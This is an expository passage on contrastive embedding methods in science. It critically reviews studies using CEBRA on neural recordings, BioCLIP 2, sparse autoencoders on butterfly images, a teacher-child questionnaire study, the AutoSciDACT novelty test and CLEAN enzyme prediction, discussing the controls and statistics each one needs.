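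The CEBRA embeddings showed a loop. Schneider and colleagues checked it with persistent cohomology, a method that finds holes in a cloud of points without relying on a plot. It places a ball around every point and lets all the balls grow. As the balls meet, separate pieces merge, and holes form and later fill in. Holes that last over a wide range of radii probably reflect the shape of the data, while short-lived ones are probably noise.

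For example, if twelve points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring points are 0.52 apart. The balls around them touch when their radius reaches 0.26, forming a closed ring with a hole in the middle. The hole disappears only when the balls' radius reaches 1 and they meet at the centre. If one point were slightly out of place, the hole would form a little later but would still last for most of this range.

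The results are Betti numbers, which count the lasting pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. A ring has the numbers 1, 1, 0, and a hollow sphere has 1, 0, 1. The sphere is the important alternative to the ring because an encoder that scatters its embeddings evenly over the sphere will produce 1, 0, 1.

Schneider and colleagues trained 500 encoders on shuffled labels and counted a hole in the real embedding only if it outlasted every hole of the same kind in those 500 runs. The real embeddings had the Betti numbers of a ring. The angle around the ring matched the rat's position in embeddings with different numbers of dimensions.

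How strongly the ring counts as evidence depends on how the pairs were formed. When the labels are position and direction, they already form a loop, because the rat runs right, turns, runs left and turns again, so any encoder that reproduces them well will show a ring. The ring from CEBRA-Time is stronger evidence because its pairing rule does not use position. To bring different laps together, the encoder must rely on activity that recurs when the rat passes the same place in the same direction.

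Both results agree with what physiologists already knew about place cells, so the experiment is a good test of CEBRA but not a discovery about the hippocampus. The method's precision in decoding position and its speed in adapting to other animals were new.

### Decoding position and comparing rats

Schneider and colleagues decoded the rat's position at each test moment by finding the training moments with the nearest embeddings and combining the rat's positions at those moments. The median error was 5.8 cm when the encoder was trained with position and direction as labels, and 44.7 cm when the labels were shuffled. The encoder trained on shuffled labels was hardly better than chance, since random guessing would give a median error of about 47 cm if the rat were equally likely to be anywhere on the track.

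Other decoders provide a harder comparison. Zhou and Wei reported an error of 12 cm for pi-VAE on one of the rats. When Schneider and colleagues gave pi-VAE the same ten-bin window as CEBRA, its error fell only to 11 cm, so the longer window alone doesn't explain CEBRA's advantage.

The recordings were divided by round trip, so CEBRA-Behaviour was tested on trips that its encoder hadn't seen. For CEBRA-Time, t-SNE and UMAP, only the decoder had separate training and test data. The embeddings were computed from the full recording, without labels. These three methods' scores measure how well position can be decoded from an embedding of that recording, but not how well the encoder would handle a new one.

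Comparing rats is harder because each has different neurons and reaches each position at different times. Schneider and colleagues divided the track into 100 bins for each direction, averaged the embeddings within each bin, and used linear regression to predict one rat's averages from another's. CEBRA-Behaviour's embeddings agreed significantly better across rats than those of pi-VAE or autoLFADS, a method that models how neural activity evolves over time.

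This agreement is partly built in, because CEBRA-Behaviour arranges each rat's activity by position and the comparison then matches the rats by position. The embeddings of two rats with completely different neural codes could agree closely if position were decodable from both. Agreement between CEBRA-Time embeddings is more informative, although averaging within position bins removes any differences unrelated to position. Schneider and colleagues chose the methods' settings to maximise consistency, so the reported values are probably somewhat too high.

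An encoder pretrained on some rats adapts quickly to a new one. After a single training step on the new rat, its decoding error fell by 10 cm, and it reached a low error sooner than an encoder trained from scratch. This would be useful for brain-machine interfaces, which need to work with little data from a new user.

### Reaching movements and films

Schneider and colleagues also analysed recordings from a monkey's somatosensory cortex, a region that processes touch and body position. The monkey moved a handle in eight directions, and on some trials the handle pushed its arm instead. Active movements had a clear start and end in the embeddings, while passive ones followed a continuous path. This pattern appeared whether the encoder was trained on the two kinds of trial separately or together, and also when the labels gave only the hand's position. Those position labels didn't specify which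 trials were active, so they explain the pattern less directly than the labels in the rat data explain the ring. However, the hand moved differently in the two kinds of trial, so the position labels could still have carried information about trial type.

On 26 held-out trials, a 16-dimensional CEBRA embedding explained 88% of the variation in hand position. The improved pi-VAE explained 82%, and a linear regression on all the neurons explained 74%. Most of the information about hand position was therefore available to a simple linear method, and CEBRA extracted more of it.

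Another experiment compared two ways of recording brain activity. Neuropixels probes detect electrical spikes directly, while calcium imaging detects a slower chemical signal that accompanies them. Each mouse watched the same 30-second film ten times while being recorded with one of the two methods. Schneider and colleagues used DINO, an image encoder, to turn each frame into a vector, then paired moments of neural activity recorded during frames with similar vectors. The embeddings from the two methods became more alike as the number of neurons increased.

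The embeddings from the two recording methods became even more alike when their encoders were trained together. But joint training pairs activity from one method with activity from the other, so it directly rewards agreement. Agreement between separately trained encoders is better evidence that the two methods capture the same information, though both encoders still used the same film frames as labels. Some differences between brain areas remained after joint training. Embeddings of two separate sets of neurons from the primary visual cortex agreed better with each other than with embeddings from other visual areas.

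CEBRA used the Neuropixels data to identify the film frame to within one second in more than 95% of cases, compared with about 7% for random guesses. It also did better than similar decoders that used the neural activity directly, and shuffling the DINO vectors made decoding poor. The encoder had learned from earlier showings of the same film and was tested on the tenth. The experiment therefore shows that CEBRA can recognise the brain's response to a familiar frame, but doesn't show that it can reconstruct what a mouse sees.

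### When the labels create the picture

When behaviour defines the pairs, the loss rewards an embedding that displays the behaviour. A flexible enough encoder can produce such an embedding on the training data even if the neurons have nothing to do with the behaviour, by memorising where each moment should go. With 120 neurons and ten time bins, each input contains 1,200 numbers. If the inputs are linearly independent, a linear map can match any labels for 1,200 moments, which is 30 seconds of recording, and a network can memorise more. An orderly plot of training data, coloured by the labels that defined the pairs, is therefore weak evidence about the brain.

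Several controls can help, and each tests for a different problem. Suppose an encoder of the rat data uses position as its label.

| Control | What it breaks | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Test on laps left out of training | Nothing | Everything |
| Shuffle the labels at random | Link between activity and position; smoothness of position over time | The neural recording |
| Shift all the labels by several minutes | Link between activity and position | The neural recording; smoothness of position |
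| Exchange each neuron's activity between laps, at matching positions and directions | Coordination between neurons within a lap | Each neuron's average response to position and direction |

Testing on new laps reveals memorisation, because what the encoder memorised about old laps won't help it there. But if an experimenter holds out random moments instead of whole laps, the test data won't be separate from the training data. Almost every test moment will have a neighbour in the training data, and neighbouring windows share nine of their ten time bins. A rat running at 50 cm per second moves only 1.25 cm between them. An encoder could then appear to decode position to within a centimetre or two by matching each test window to its neighbour, without any place code.

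Shuffling the labels at random would not reveal this problem. After the shuffle, the neighbouring window has an unrelated label, so copying it no longer helps and decoding fails, as the experimenter hoped. Shifting the labels keeps neighbouring labels similar. If decoding still works with shifted labels, the encoder must be exploiting the overlap between windows or some slow change in the recording. (The experimenter should try several shifts, because a rat that runs regular laps may return to the same place after the chosen delay.)

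The random shuffle is still useful for measuring what the method produces from meaningless labels. In Schneider and colleagues' experiments, encoders trained on shuffled labels gave unstructured embeddings, so the encoders evidently didn't memorise the labels. But shuffled labels are especially hard to memorise, because the encoder may need to send two nearly identical windows to opposite sides of the sphere. An encoder that fails to fit them might still fit smooth labels that are equally unrelated to the neurons.

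Shuffling the neural data can test other claims. If the encoder sees one time bin at a time, shuffling whole bins is equivalent to shuffling the labels. Shuffling each neuron's activity separately, among time bins with the same position and direction, tests whether the neurons coordinate beyond their individual responses to these variables. The ring should remain after this shuffle, because independent place cells are enough to produce it. The ring is therefore evidence that the population represents position and direction, but not that the neurons interact to maintain it.

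CEBRA-Time needs a different control because it has no behaviour labels to shuffle. One option is to shift each neuron's activity in time by a different amount, which preserves its slow fluctuations but breaks its relation to the other neurons. If the embedding has the same shape afterwards, the shape doesn't depend on the neurons' joint activity.

For all of these shuffles, the experimenter must retrain the encoder on the altered data. Shuffling labels only after training tests the decoder, but the encoder can't overfit to shuffled labels it was never trained on. Even an embedding that passes every control may omit most of the neural activity. Training an encoder on position doesn't reward it for preserving anything else, so accurate decoding is little evidence of what else the neurons represent.

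### Which neurons carry which factor

An embedding that tracks position doesn't show which neurons carry information about position. One could measure how much each coordinate of the embedding changes when a single neuron's activity changes. These rates form the encoder's Jacobian, $J_f$, which has a row for each coordinate and a column for each neuron. However, the Jacobian describes how the encoder calculates position, which can involve neurons that don't respond to position.

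Suppose neuron 1 fires in proportion to position plus speed, and neuron 2 in proportion to speed alone. To recover position, the encoder must subtract the second neuron's activity from the first's. In the matrices below, $J_g$ describes how the neurons respond to the factors, with a row for each neuron and a column for each factor:

$$J_g = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_f = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

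The first row of $J_f$ gives neuron 2 a weight of −1 for position, although this neuron doesn't respond to position. Inverting $J_f$ gives $J_g$, whose zero entry correctly shows that neuron 2 doesn't depend on position.

The same idea works for nonlinear encoders, one moment at a time. If the factors $z$ produce the activity $g(z)$, and the encoder recovers them up to a linear map $A$, then $f(g(z)) = Az$. Differentiating both sides gives

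$$J_f\,J_g = A$$

If there are as many neurons as factors, then $J_f^{-1} = J_g A^{-1}$. The inverse therefore shows how the neurons respond to the factors, provided that $A$ doesn't mix the factors. In the example, suppose the encoder's first coordinate is 0.6 times position plus 0.8 times speed, and its second is −0.8 times position plus 0.6 times speed. Then $J_f^{-1}$ contains no zeros, and neuron 2 appears to respond to both coordinates. The experimenter has to fix the axes first, for instance by training one coordinate on position labels and another on speed labels.

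Real recordings have more neurons than factors, so $J_f$ has no ordinary inverse, and many encoders recover the factors equally well. If a third neuron always fires exactly like the second, the encoder can ignore it and still recover both position and speed. The pseudo-inverse, which extends the inverse to matrices that aren't square, would then give neuron 3 only zeros, as if it didn't respond to speed. A penalty on the size of $J_f$ solves this problem. The smallest weights that recover position subtract half of neuron 2's activity and half of neuron 3's, and the pseudo-inverse correctly shows that both neurons respond to speed.

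The method therefore requires an encoder that recovers the factors, separate axes for them, and the smallest possible Jacobian. Even when these conditions are met, the result describes statistical dependence, not how the neurons are connected. A neuron's activity may vary with position only because it receives signals from another neuron whose activity does.

### Gait problems in Parkinson's disease

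In *Deep neurobehavioral phenotyping uncovers neural fingerprints of locomotor deficits in Parkinson's disease*, Garulli, Merk and colleagues (2026) used CEBRA to look for signals that accompany sudden interruptions in walking. An implanted device might one day use such signals to time brain stimulation.

The researchers injected six rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine-producing neurons on one side of the brain, a standard model of Parkinson's disease. From video, they labelled each moment as gait, stationary movement (such as grooming) or akinesia, an almost complete lack of movement. They also recorded electrical activity from the surface of the motor cortex and calculated 108 features of the signal, such as its strength in different frequency bands.

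CEBRA used the three labels to form pairs, and the three states occupied different regions of the embedding. This separation isn't surprising, because the loss directly rewards it, as in supervised contrastive learning. Performance on unseen data is better evidence. Garulli and colleagues repeatedly trained on 50 recorded runs and tested on the other five. CEBRA with a nearest-neighbour classifier had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.73, compared with 0.64 for linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a simpler method.

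CEBRA correctly identified 68% of akinetic moments, compared with 56% for LDA, but LDA did slightly better on the other moments, at 82% to CEBRA's 80%. Averaged over the two groups, accuracy was 74% for CEBRA and 69% for LDA. Some of this gain may come from context, because CEBRA received a full second of data around each moment. The tests used new runs but not necessarily new rats, so they don't show how well the classifier would work on a new animal. When Garulli and colleagues trained CEBRA on shuffled labels, the embedding collapsed, which suggests that the separation depended on the real labels.

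Garulli and colleagues identified the important features by randomising one at a time in the test data and measuring how much the classification worsened. Hjorth complexity, which measures how far a signal departs from a pure sine wave, ranked highly for both CEBRA and LDA. Like the weights in the encoder's Jacobian, this ranking shows what the classifier uses, and a feature can rank highly because it corrects for another, so they also examined the features directly. On average over 75 episodes of akinesia, Hjorth complexity began to rise shortly before onset, while Hjorth mobility, a measure of the signal's average frequency, declined.

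These direct comparisons don't depend on the geometry of the embedding, but they used the same rats that had helped to select the features. Two human patients provided an independent test. In one, Hjorth complexity rose and mobility fell during freezing episodes, as in the rats, but gamma activity changed in the opposite direction. The other patient showed no change, perhaps because one electrode was slightly outside its target. Only eight freezing episodes from one patient support the result in humans, so Hjorth complexity is still a candidate marker that needs further study.

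### Brain activity under psilocybin

In *Psychedelics align brain activity with context*, Stoliker, Novelli and colleagues (2026) applied CEBRA-Time to brain scans of people who had taken psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms. Sixty-two adults with no previous psychedelic experience were each scanned once without the drug and once starting about 80 minutes after a 19 mg dose. In both sessions they rested, did a guided meditation, listened to music and watched a silent film of clouds, always in that order.

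For each of the 54 people with complete data, an encoder turned the activity of 332 brain regions at each moment into a point in three dimensions. A classifier then used the point to identify what the person was doing. Under psilocybin, its accuracy was higher for people who reported a stronger mystical experience, with a correlation of 0.64 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.45 to 0.77). Accuracy also correlated with self-reported changes in mindset the next day, at 0.40. Modularity, a standard measure of how separate the brain's networks are, predicted neither.

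Stoliker and colleagues conclude that psilocybin aligns brain activity with its context, even though brain activity looks disordered in measures averaged over time. But participants did each of the four activities in a single block of time, and CEBRA-Time places nearby moments close together. Any slow change during the session will therefore tend to separate the four blocks, even if the brain doesn't respond to the activities at all. The drug's effects also change during a session, and they may change more in people who have stronger experiences. This could produce the reported correlation between block separation and strength of experience without any alignment to context.

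The scans without the drug are a partial control because the activities came in the same order. In six people with strong experiences, accuracy was about 62% without psilocybin and 98% with it. Always choosing the longest activity would give 36%. Before the drug, clusters were no more clearly separated in people who later had strong experiences than in people who later had weak ones, so the difference is not a fixed trait of these people or their scans. But the scans without the drug can't control for slow changes that the drug causes.

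Stoliker and colleagues reply that clustering was already strong during rest, the first activity, before any effect of order could build up. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the encoder trained on all four blocks together and the clustering score compares distances within a block with distances to other blocks. Changes later in the session can therefore make the rest block look more distinct.

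They also repeated the analysis with principal component analysis, t-SNE and Isomap, which all showed a similar separation in people with strong experiences. These methods don't pair neighbouring moments, so contrastive training alone didn't create the separation. But they would still detect a slow change in the recording. Retraining the encoder ten times for twelve of the participants gave similar clusters, so the result is stable, but this doesn't show what causes it.

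To find out which brain networks mattered most, they replaced one network's activity under psilocybin with the same person's activity without it, and ran the analysis again. Replacing either the visual network or the default mode network, which is active during inward-directed thought, lowered accuracy by about 6 to 8 percentage points. Because this method changes the encoder's input directly, it tests which signals the analysis depends on. The experiment included only six people, and the calculation of each network's share of the total effect leaves out networks whose replacement improved accuracy.

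A new experiment could separate context from time by varying the order of the activities or including two periods of rest. If context shapes the embedding, the two rest periods should lie close together even with music between them. A simpler control, which needs no new scans, would be to split a single long activity into four consecutive parts and train a classifier to distinguish them. If its accuracy also rose with the strength of the experience, slow change over time could plausibly explain the original correlation.

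## Contrastive embeddings in biology, physics and psychology

CEBRA's ring matched what physiologists already knew about place cells. Most scientific uses of contrastive embeddings also recover known structure. An embedding contributes more when it leads researchers to an untested hypothesis, such as a function for an uncharacterised protein, and most when they then confirm that hypothesis by a method that doesn't involve the embedding. Its contribution depends less on how orderly it looks than on what researchers do next.

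### Traits in a space trained on species names

In *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP-style model on 214 million images of organisms from museums, camera traps, citizen scientists and other sources. They paired each image with text that names the organism by its taxonomic ranks, scientific name or common name. The labels cover about 952,000 taxa and were not written to describe habitat, age or sex, but the researchers report that the embedding still reflects ecological traits and preserves variation within species.

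The opening example is Darwin's finches, whose embeddings run from small beaks to large ones across a flat map. The original CLIP's embeddings don't show this order. But beak size is visible in photographs and helps to tell the species apart, so representing it helps the encoder match photographs to text. The text also contains some size information, since three of the species are called the large, medium and small ground finch. Rotating a flat map also changes the species' left-to-right order. Three species that don't lie on a line can be put in any order this way, and four species in 12 of the 24 possible orders. With many more species, a match with beak size would be much less likely to occur by chance.

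There is more evidence about habitat. On t-SNE maps of fish images, freshwater species separated more clearly from the others as the training set grew from 1 million to 214 million images. Gu and colleagues also froze several encoders and trained simple classifiers on the resulting embeddings. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent and includes DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images alone.

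| Task | CLIP | DINOv2 | BioCLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish habitat | 27.9 | 37.4 | 39.8 |
| Traits and other attributes (NeWT) | 83.4 | 83.7 | 89.1 |
| Animal attributes (AwA2) | 61.6 | 48.6 | 69.5 |
| New plant species | 18.2 | 28.1 | 48.6 |
| Plant disease | 22.3 | 38.6 | 40.4 |

BioCLIP 2 did best on every task, but on fish habitat it beat DINOv2 by only 2.4 points. A good image encoder can therefore capture much of what predicts habitat without being trained on species names.

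Gu and colleagues attribute the ecological structure to the taxonomy in the labels. Training draws related species together because they share the higher ranks, and such species often live in similar ways. When Gu and colleagues trained on scientific names alone, accuracy on fish habitat fell by 1.3 points in a smaller version of the experiment. Those labels still contained some taxonomy, because a scientific name begins with the genus.

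If this explanation is right, the embedding may predict habitat because it encodes a fish's family rather than any adaptation to fresh water. One could check this by predicting each fish's habitat from its family name alone, or by testing the classifier on families absent from its training data. The habitat labels come from outside the contrastive training, so they are a fair check on the classifier, but they can't show whether its predictions depend on ancestry or ecology.

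### Why differences within a species can survive

Juveniles and adults of a species kept distinct embeddings, even though every image of the species was paired with the same name. As the training set grew, classifiers trained on one life stage got better at recognising the same species at another, and other classifiers got better at telling the stages apart.

Gu and colleagues explain this with a theorem. Let $\mu_k$ be the prototype of species $k$, let $\tau$ be the temperature, and let $\delta$ be the difference between one image of species $s$ and that species' prototype. When the species are well separated, the loss constrains $\delta$ through

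$$\delta^{\top}\Big[\frac{1}{2\tau^{2}}\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mu_k\mu_k^{\top}-\mu_s\mu_s^{\top}\Big)\Big]\delta$$

where $w_k$ is the weight that the softmax gives to species $k$. Every term multiplies $\delta$ by some prototype, so the whole expression is zero if $\delta$ is perpendicular to all of them.

Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 raises the loss only slightly. If an adult's embedding has a component of 0.3 perpendicular to all the prototypes, its highest possible cosine with its own species falls from 1 to 0.95. At a temperature of 0.01, the exponent is still 95 for its own species, compared with 0 for an unrelated species with a cosine of 0.

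The theorem therefore shows that the loss allows differences between juveniles and adults, but not that it encourages them, so they must come from something else. Gu and colleagues started from a CLIP model already trained on general captions and mixed 26 million general image-text pairs into the new training data. Either choice could have preserved such differences. With 952,000 taxa, there may also be no direction exactly perpendicular to every prototype.

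They measured the effect by the share of variation within species that lies in the space spanned by the species' mean embeddings. This share fell with more training data. However, unrelated directions would also give a low share, because most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to any small set of others. In 768 dimensions, a random direction has on average only 3/768 of its squared length, or 0.4%, in the span of three species' means. The classifiers that distinguish life stages are better evidence that the variation is orderly.

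Biologists already knew the beak sizes, habitats and life stages that the embedding recovers. Gu and colleagues didn't use it to predict an unknown trait and then check the prediction by examining the animal.

### Searching for traits with sparse autoencoders

*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a sparse autoencoder can find traits that nobody had specified. The experiments mainly use DINOv3, which is not a contrastive encoder in the sense used here, so the results are evidence about the search method more than about contrastive embeddings.

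They did test one contrastive image-text model, the Perception Encoder, on photographs of everyday scenes. For each object class, they looked for the single SAE feature that best picked out the image patches showing that class. With DINOv3, 57.6% of classes had a feature that reached an average precision of at least 0.3. With the Perception Encoder, only 9.2% did, although its SAE reconstructed the embeddings more accurately.

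Beattie and colleagues suggest that self-supervised training like DINOv3's makes embeddings easier to split into concepts. But DINOv3 and the Perception Encoder also differ in other ways, and the choice of layer may matter, since the Perception Encoder's developers had reported that its best embeddings are not at the network's output.

The scientific test used 24,800 images of *Heliconius* butterflies. Two species, *H. erato* and *H. melpomene*, have evolved wing patterns so similar that a novice can hardly tell some of their subspecies apart, but experts know small differences. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on DINOv3's embeddings of image patches. They then ranked the features by how well each one separated the two species within a mimic pair, using

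$$\text{selectivity} = 2\,\Big|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2}-\frac12\Big|$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of images of the first and second species. $U$ counts the pairings of an image of the first species with an image of the second in which the first image activates the feature more strongly. If that happens in 90% of pairings, the selectivity is 0.8. A feature that doesn't distinguish the two species scores about 0.

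In all three mimic pairs, the top feature matched a known diagnostic trait: the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of its rays, or the position of the red patch on the forewing. A butterfly specialist among the researchers judged that three to five of the top five features for each pair matched known traits. The *H. melpomene* image that most strongly activated the ray feature turned out to be an *H. erato* that had been mislabelled in the collection.

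Choosing the best of thousands of features inflates the score. With 50 images per species and 16,384 independent features unrelated to species, the highest selectivity would be about 0.5 by chance. Repeating the selection with shuffled species labels would show how high a score must be to exceed chance. The expert's judgement also protects against features that separate the species through lighting or photographic style. This check would be stronger if the expert had also judged randomly chosen features without knowing which ones had been selected for their scores.

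Features that matched no known trait are the natural place to look for discoveries, but they may also be artifacts. Beattie and colleagues claim no new biological finding and leave the search for one to future work. Their results on fish suggest that rare traits will be hard to find, since SAE features recovered common body parts more reliably than rare ones.

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats sparse autoencoder (SAE) features as testable hypotheses about vision models. *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026) uses an SAE to mark regions of an organism and a multimodal language model to describe the trait. Even a fluent description needs to be checked against the specimen, because neither step guarantees that the SAE feature responds to the trait described.

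### Matching teachers to children

In *Different representation learning objectives recover distinct latent structures*, Cao, Kyriakides and Vrasidas (2026) applied contrastive learning to questionnaires from preschools in Cyprus. Teachers answered 139 questions about their own wellbeing, burnout, confidence and workplace, and rated each child on 82 items about behaviour. Each positive pair combined a teacher's answers about themselves with the ratings of one child in their class, which gave 757 pairs from at most 96 teachers. Two encoders, trained with InfoNCE to match the two halves of each pair, placed the answers and the ratings in a shared space.

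Cao and colleagues then ranked all 757 children by their similarity to each teacher. The matched child came first in 7.27% of cases and among the first ten in 56.14%. With principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, the figures were only 0.13% and 1.98%. The 0.13% is exactly chance, 1 in 757. This is expected, because PCA isn't designed to give teachers and children a shared set of axes.

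The score was 7.27% out of a possible 12.7%. A teacher's answers are the same in every pair, so all the children in a class share one teacher embedding, and only one child can rank first for it. With 96 teachers, a model could match at most 96 of the 757 pairs. This one matched 55, so for 55 teachers the nearest child was one of their own pupils.

The encoders had trained on these same pairs, however, so they may have memorised some of them. Each teacher also filled in both questionnaires in a pair. A teacher who tends to choose extreme answers may do so on both, and an encoder could match the two by answering style rather than by a real link between teacher and children. Testing the encoders on teachers they hadn't seen would address the first problem, and having another adult rate the children would address the second.

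The contrastive embedding carried little information about behaviour. Cao and colleagues divided the children into four clusters and compared their average scores on three behaviour scales: the SDQ (difficulties), the ASBI (social behaviour) and the CBRS (classroom behaviour). The table gives the F statistic for each scale, which is about 1 when the clusters differ no more than expected by chance.

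| Method | Matched child in first ten (%) | F, SDQ | F, ASBI | F, CBRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 1.98 | 161.79 | 682.54 | 834.08 |
| Contrastive | 56.14 | 1.09 | 1.53 | 4.53 |
| Contrastive plus behaviour prediction | 4.36 | 1.48 | 3.61 | 16.93 |

The contrastive clusters showed a statistically significant difference only on the CBRS. Their silhouette coefficients were also low, between 0.076 and 0.085. For one child, this coefficient is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is the average distance to children in the same cluster and $b$ is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. A value of 0.08 means the child's own cluster is only 8% closer than the nearest other one.

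The pairing explains the result, because it treats every child in a class as a partner of the same teacher embedding. An ideal encoder would therefore give all these children the same similarity to that embedding. Only what distinguishes one teacher's set of ratings from another's helps to identify the teacher, so differences between a calm child and a disruptive one in the same class don't help. The teacher acts as a class label does in supervised contrastive learning, and differences in behaviour are variation among examples with the same label.

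PCA kept more of the behaviour because it describes the children's ratings without taking the teachers into account. But its large F values don't establish that there are four types of children, because Cao and colleagues compared the clusters on the same ratings they had used to form them. If 770 children's scores followed a single bell curve with no groups, splitting them at the median would still give two halves with an F of about 1,350. Another method in the study looked for dense groups in a compressed version of the ratings, found none and classed all 770 children as noise, so behaviour may vary continuously.

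The third row of the table comes from a model that Cao and colleagues trained to match teachers and predict behaviour at once. Its silhouette coefficients rose to between 0.34 and 0.59, but a linear probe on its embeddings predicted SDQ scores no better than the average score would (cross-validated $R^2$ of −0.009), so tight clusters need not reflect behaviour. The combined loss started at about 5,061, compared with about 30 for matching alone, so the behaviour term probably dominated training. The fall in matching accuracy may reflect that imbalance as much as a conflict between the two goals.

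The study's contribution is methodological, since who taught whom was already on record. Its comparison shows how strongly the choice of pairs determines which part of the same data an embedding represents.

### A statistical test for novelty

*AutoSciDACT* (Bright-Thonney, Reissel and colleagues, 2025) presents a pipeline meant to find phenomena that nobody has described in advance. It trains an encoder on known kinds of event, then tests whether new data contain anything else. In the particle physics experiment, the data were simulated jets, the sprays of particles that come out of proton collisions. Any two jets from the same kind of process formed a positive pair, as in supervised contrastive learning, and a smaller classification loss helped separate the kinds. The encoder reduced each jet to four numbers, because statistical tests need far more data as the number of dimensions grows.

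The test compares two samples in this four-dimensional space. The reference sample $\mathcal{R}$ contains only known kinds, and the observed sample $\mathcal{D}$ may contain something new. A method called the New Physics Learning Machine fits a flexible function $f$ so that the density of the observed data is the reference density times $e^{f(x)}$. Where the samples agree, $f$ should be near zero. The method then computes

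$$t = 2\Big[\sum_{x\in\mathcal D} f(x) - w\sum_{x\in\mathcal R}\big(e^{f(x)}-1\big)\Big]$$

where $w$ scales the larger reference sample down to the number of events expected.

Suppose the reference predicts 100 events in one region, the observed sample has 130, and the two match everywhere else. The best $f$ is then $\ln 1.3$, or 0.262, in that region and zero elsewhere, so $t = 2(130 \times 0.262 - 100 \times 0.3)$, or about 8.2. For a region chosen in advance, this would be an excess of about 2.9 standard deviations.

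The function can look for excesses anywhere, and any cloud of points has some clumps, so a large $t$ can arise by chance. The pipeline therefore draws 500 samples from the known kinds alone, repeats the whole fit on each, and counts how often $t$ is at least as large as the observed value. The evidence for novelty comes from this test rather than from the embedding, because seeing a clump on a plot doesn't tell a person how often such clumps appear by chance.

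Bright-Thonney and colleagues tested the pipeline by withholding one kind of event from the encoder and adding small amounts of it to the observed data. Across their datasets, the test could detect additions as small as 1% at a significance of about three standard deviations. In a sample of 10,000 jets, that is 100 jets from the withheld Higgs boson decay. With gravitational-wave detector data, the withheld signals landed near a known kind in the embedding. They would have been hard to flag one at a time, but the test could detect that the region held more events than expected.

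Some of these figures are optimistic. With 500 simulated samples, the smallest share that can be measured is 1 in 500, or about 2.9 standard deviations, so anything higher is estimated from a fitted curve. The test also has a width setting that determines the size of the clumps it can find. The main results include the best of six widths, which the researchers could identify only because they knew what they had hidden. They also report an average over all six, which is a better guide to a real search. On a small set of mouse liver images, two simpler tests did better.

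A significant result means that the two samples differ, but it doesn't identify the cause. Bright-Thonney and colleagues demonstrated this with CIFAR-10.1, a collection of photographs whose makers used the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 and tried to match it. For five of the six widths, the test separated the collections by more than ten standard deviations, even though no new kind of object was present. In a laboratory, an inaccurate simulation, a recalibrated detector or a change in the proportions of known events could also produce a significant result. Physicists have to rule these out before calling a deviation a discovery.

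A negative result is also hard to interpret. Feature suppression may have removed the feature that would have revealed a new kind, and the theory of supervised contrastive learning doesn't predict where an unseen class will land. Results also depend on accurate labels. When the researchers mislabelled 10% of the training jets, the significance of one test fell from about four standard deviations to two.

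They also ran the pipeline on real collisions recorded in 2011 and 2012 to see if it could find the Higgs boson without prior information about it. They trained the encoder on simulated events in which two Z bosons decay into four electrons, four muons or two of each. The result was not highly significant, and neither was that of a direct search using the particles' combined mass, because these data contain few Higgs events. But the most anomalous real events clustered between 120 and 130 GeV, near the boson's known mass of 125 GeV.

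That agreement supports the method, though the mass isn't fully independent of the anomaly score, because the encoder's inputs include the energies and momenta that physicists use to calculate the mass. Here the method recovered a known particle, but on new data the same procedure would produce a hypothesis with a measured false-alarm rate, which a plot doesn't provide.

### Enzyme predictions tested in the laboratory

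Sequencing has produced far more protein sequences than chemists can study. Yu, Cui and colleagues (2023) note in *Enzyme function prediction using contrastive learning* that human curators had reviewed fewer than 0.3% of the roughly 190 million sequences in the UniProt database. Their model, CLEAN, predicts an enzyme's EC number, a four-part code for the reaction it speeds up. The first part gives the broad type of reaction, and the later parts narrow it down.

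CLEAN treated two enzymes with the same EC number as a positive pair and enzymes with different numbers as negatives, favoring negatives already close to the anchor. It passed sequence embeddings from ESM-1b, an existing protein language model, through a further network trained with the contrastive loss. To interpret the embedding space, Yu and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all training enzymes with the same EC number. They then measured the distance from a new enzyme to each average and chose the EC numbers whose averages were unusually close.

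CLEAN had an F1 score of 0.499 on 392 enzymes added to the curated database after training, compared with 0.309 for ProteInfer, the next best tool tested. Its advantage was greatest for functions with few known examples. It also did much better than ESM-1b embeddings without the contrastive step, so the contrastive training contributed to its performance. However, its precision was 0.597, so roughly four in ten of its predictions were wrong, and each prediction should be treated as a hypothesis until it is tested.

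Yu and colleagues collected 36 poorly annotated enzymes thought to attach halogens such as chlorine or fluorine to other molecules. They tested the three for which the database and the published literature disagreed. All three act on a molecule called SAM. The product is a halogenated form of adenosine if the enzyme uses fluoride or chloride, and plain adenosine if it uses water. The researchers purified each enzyme, mixed it with SAM and the possible reactants, separated the products and identified them by mass.

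The enzyme MJ1651 produced plain adenosine, so it splits SAM with water, as CLEAN had predicted. None of the comparison tools predicted this correctly, and UniProt had recorded the enzyme as attaching a halogen. TTHA0338, which belongs to a protein family with no known function, catalysed the same reaction, as predicted by both CLEAN and BLASTp, the standard search for similar sequences. The third enzyme, SsFlA, could use fluoride, chloride or water, and CLEAN had assigned it all three functions. This was probably an easier case, because SsFlA shares 87.6% of its sequence with a well-studied enzyme.

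These results reach the highest of the three grades because the reaction products don't depend on the embedding or on the labels that trained it. But the sample is small, and three successes out of three are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 37%. The enzymes also came from a single group, and their reactions already had EC numbers. The experiments confirm what the enzymes do but don't show which sequence features CLEAN's predictions depended on.

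CLEAN predicts a protein's function from the nearest enzyme class in its embedding space. Every protein has a nearest class, so CLEAN can't recognise one that isn't an enzyme, as *EnzymeNet* (2023) points out. *Functional protein mining with conformal guarantees* (2025) addresses how to decide when a distance is small enough to trust. Conformal methods use enzymes with known functions to choose a cutoff that keeps the error rate below a set level, provided the new enzymes resemble the known ones.

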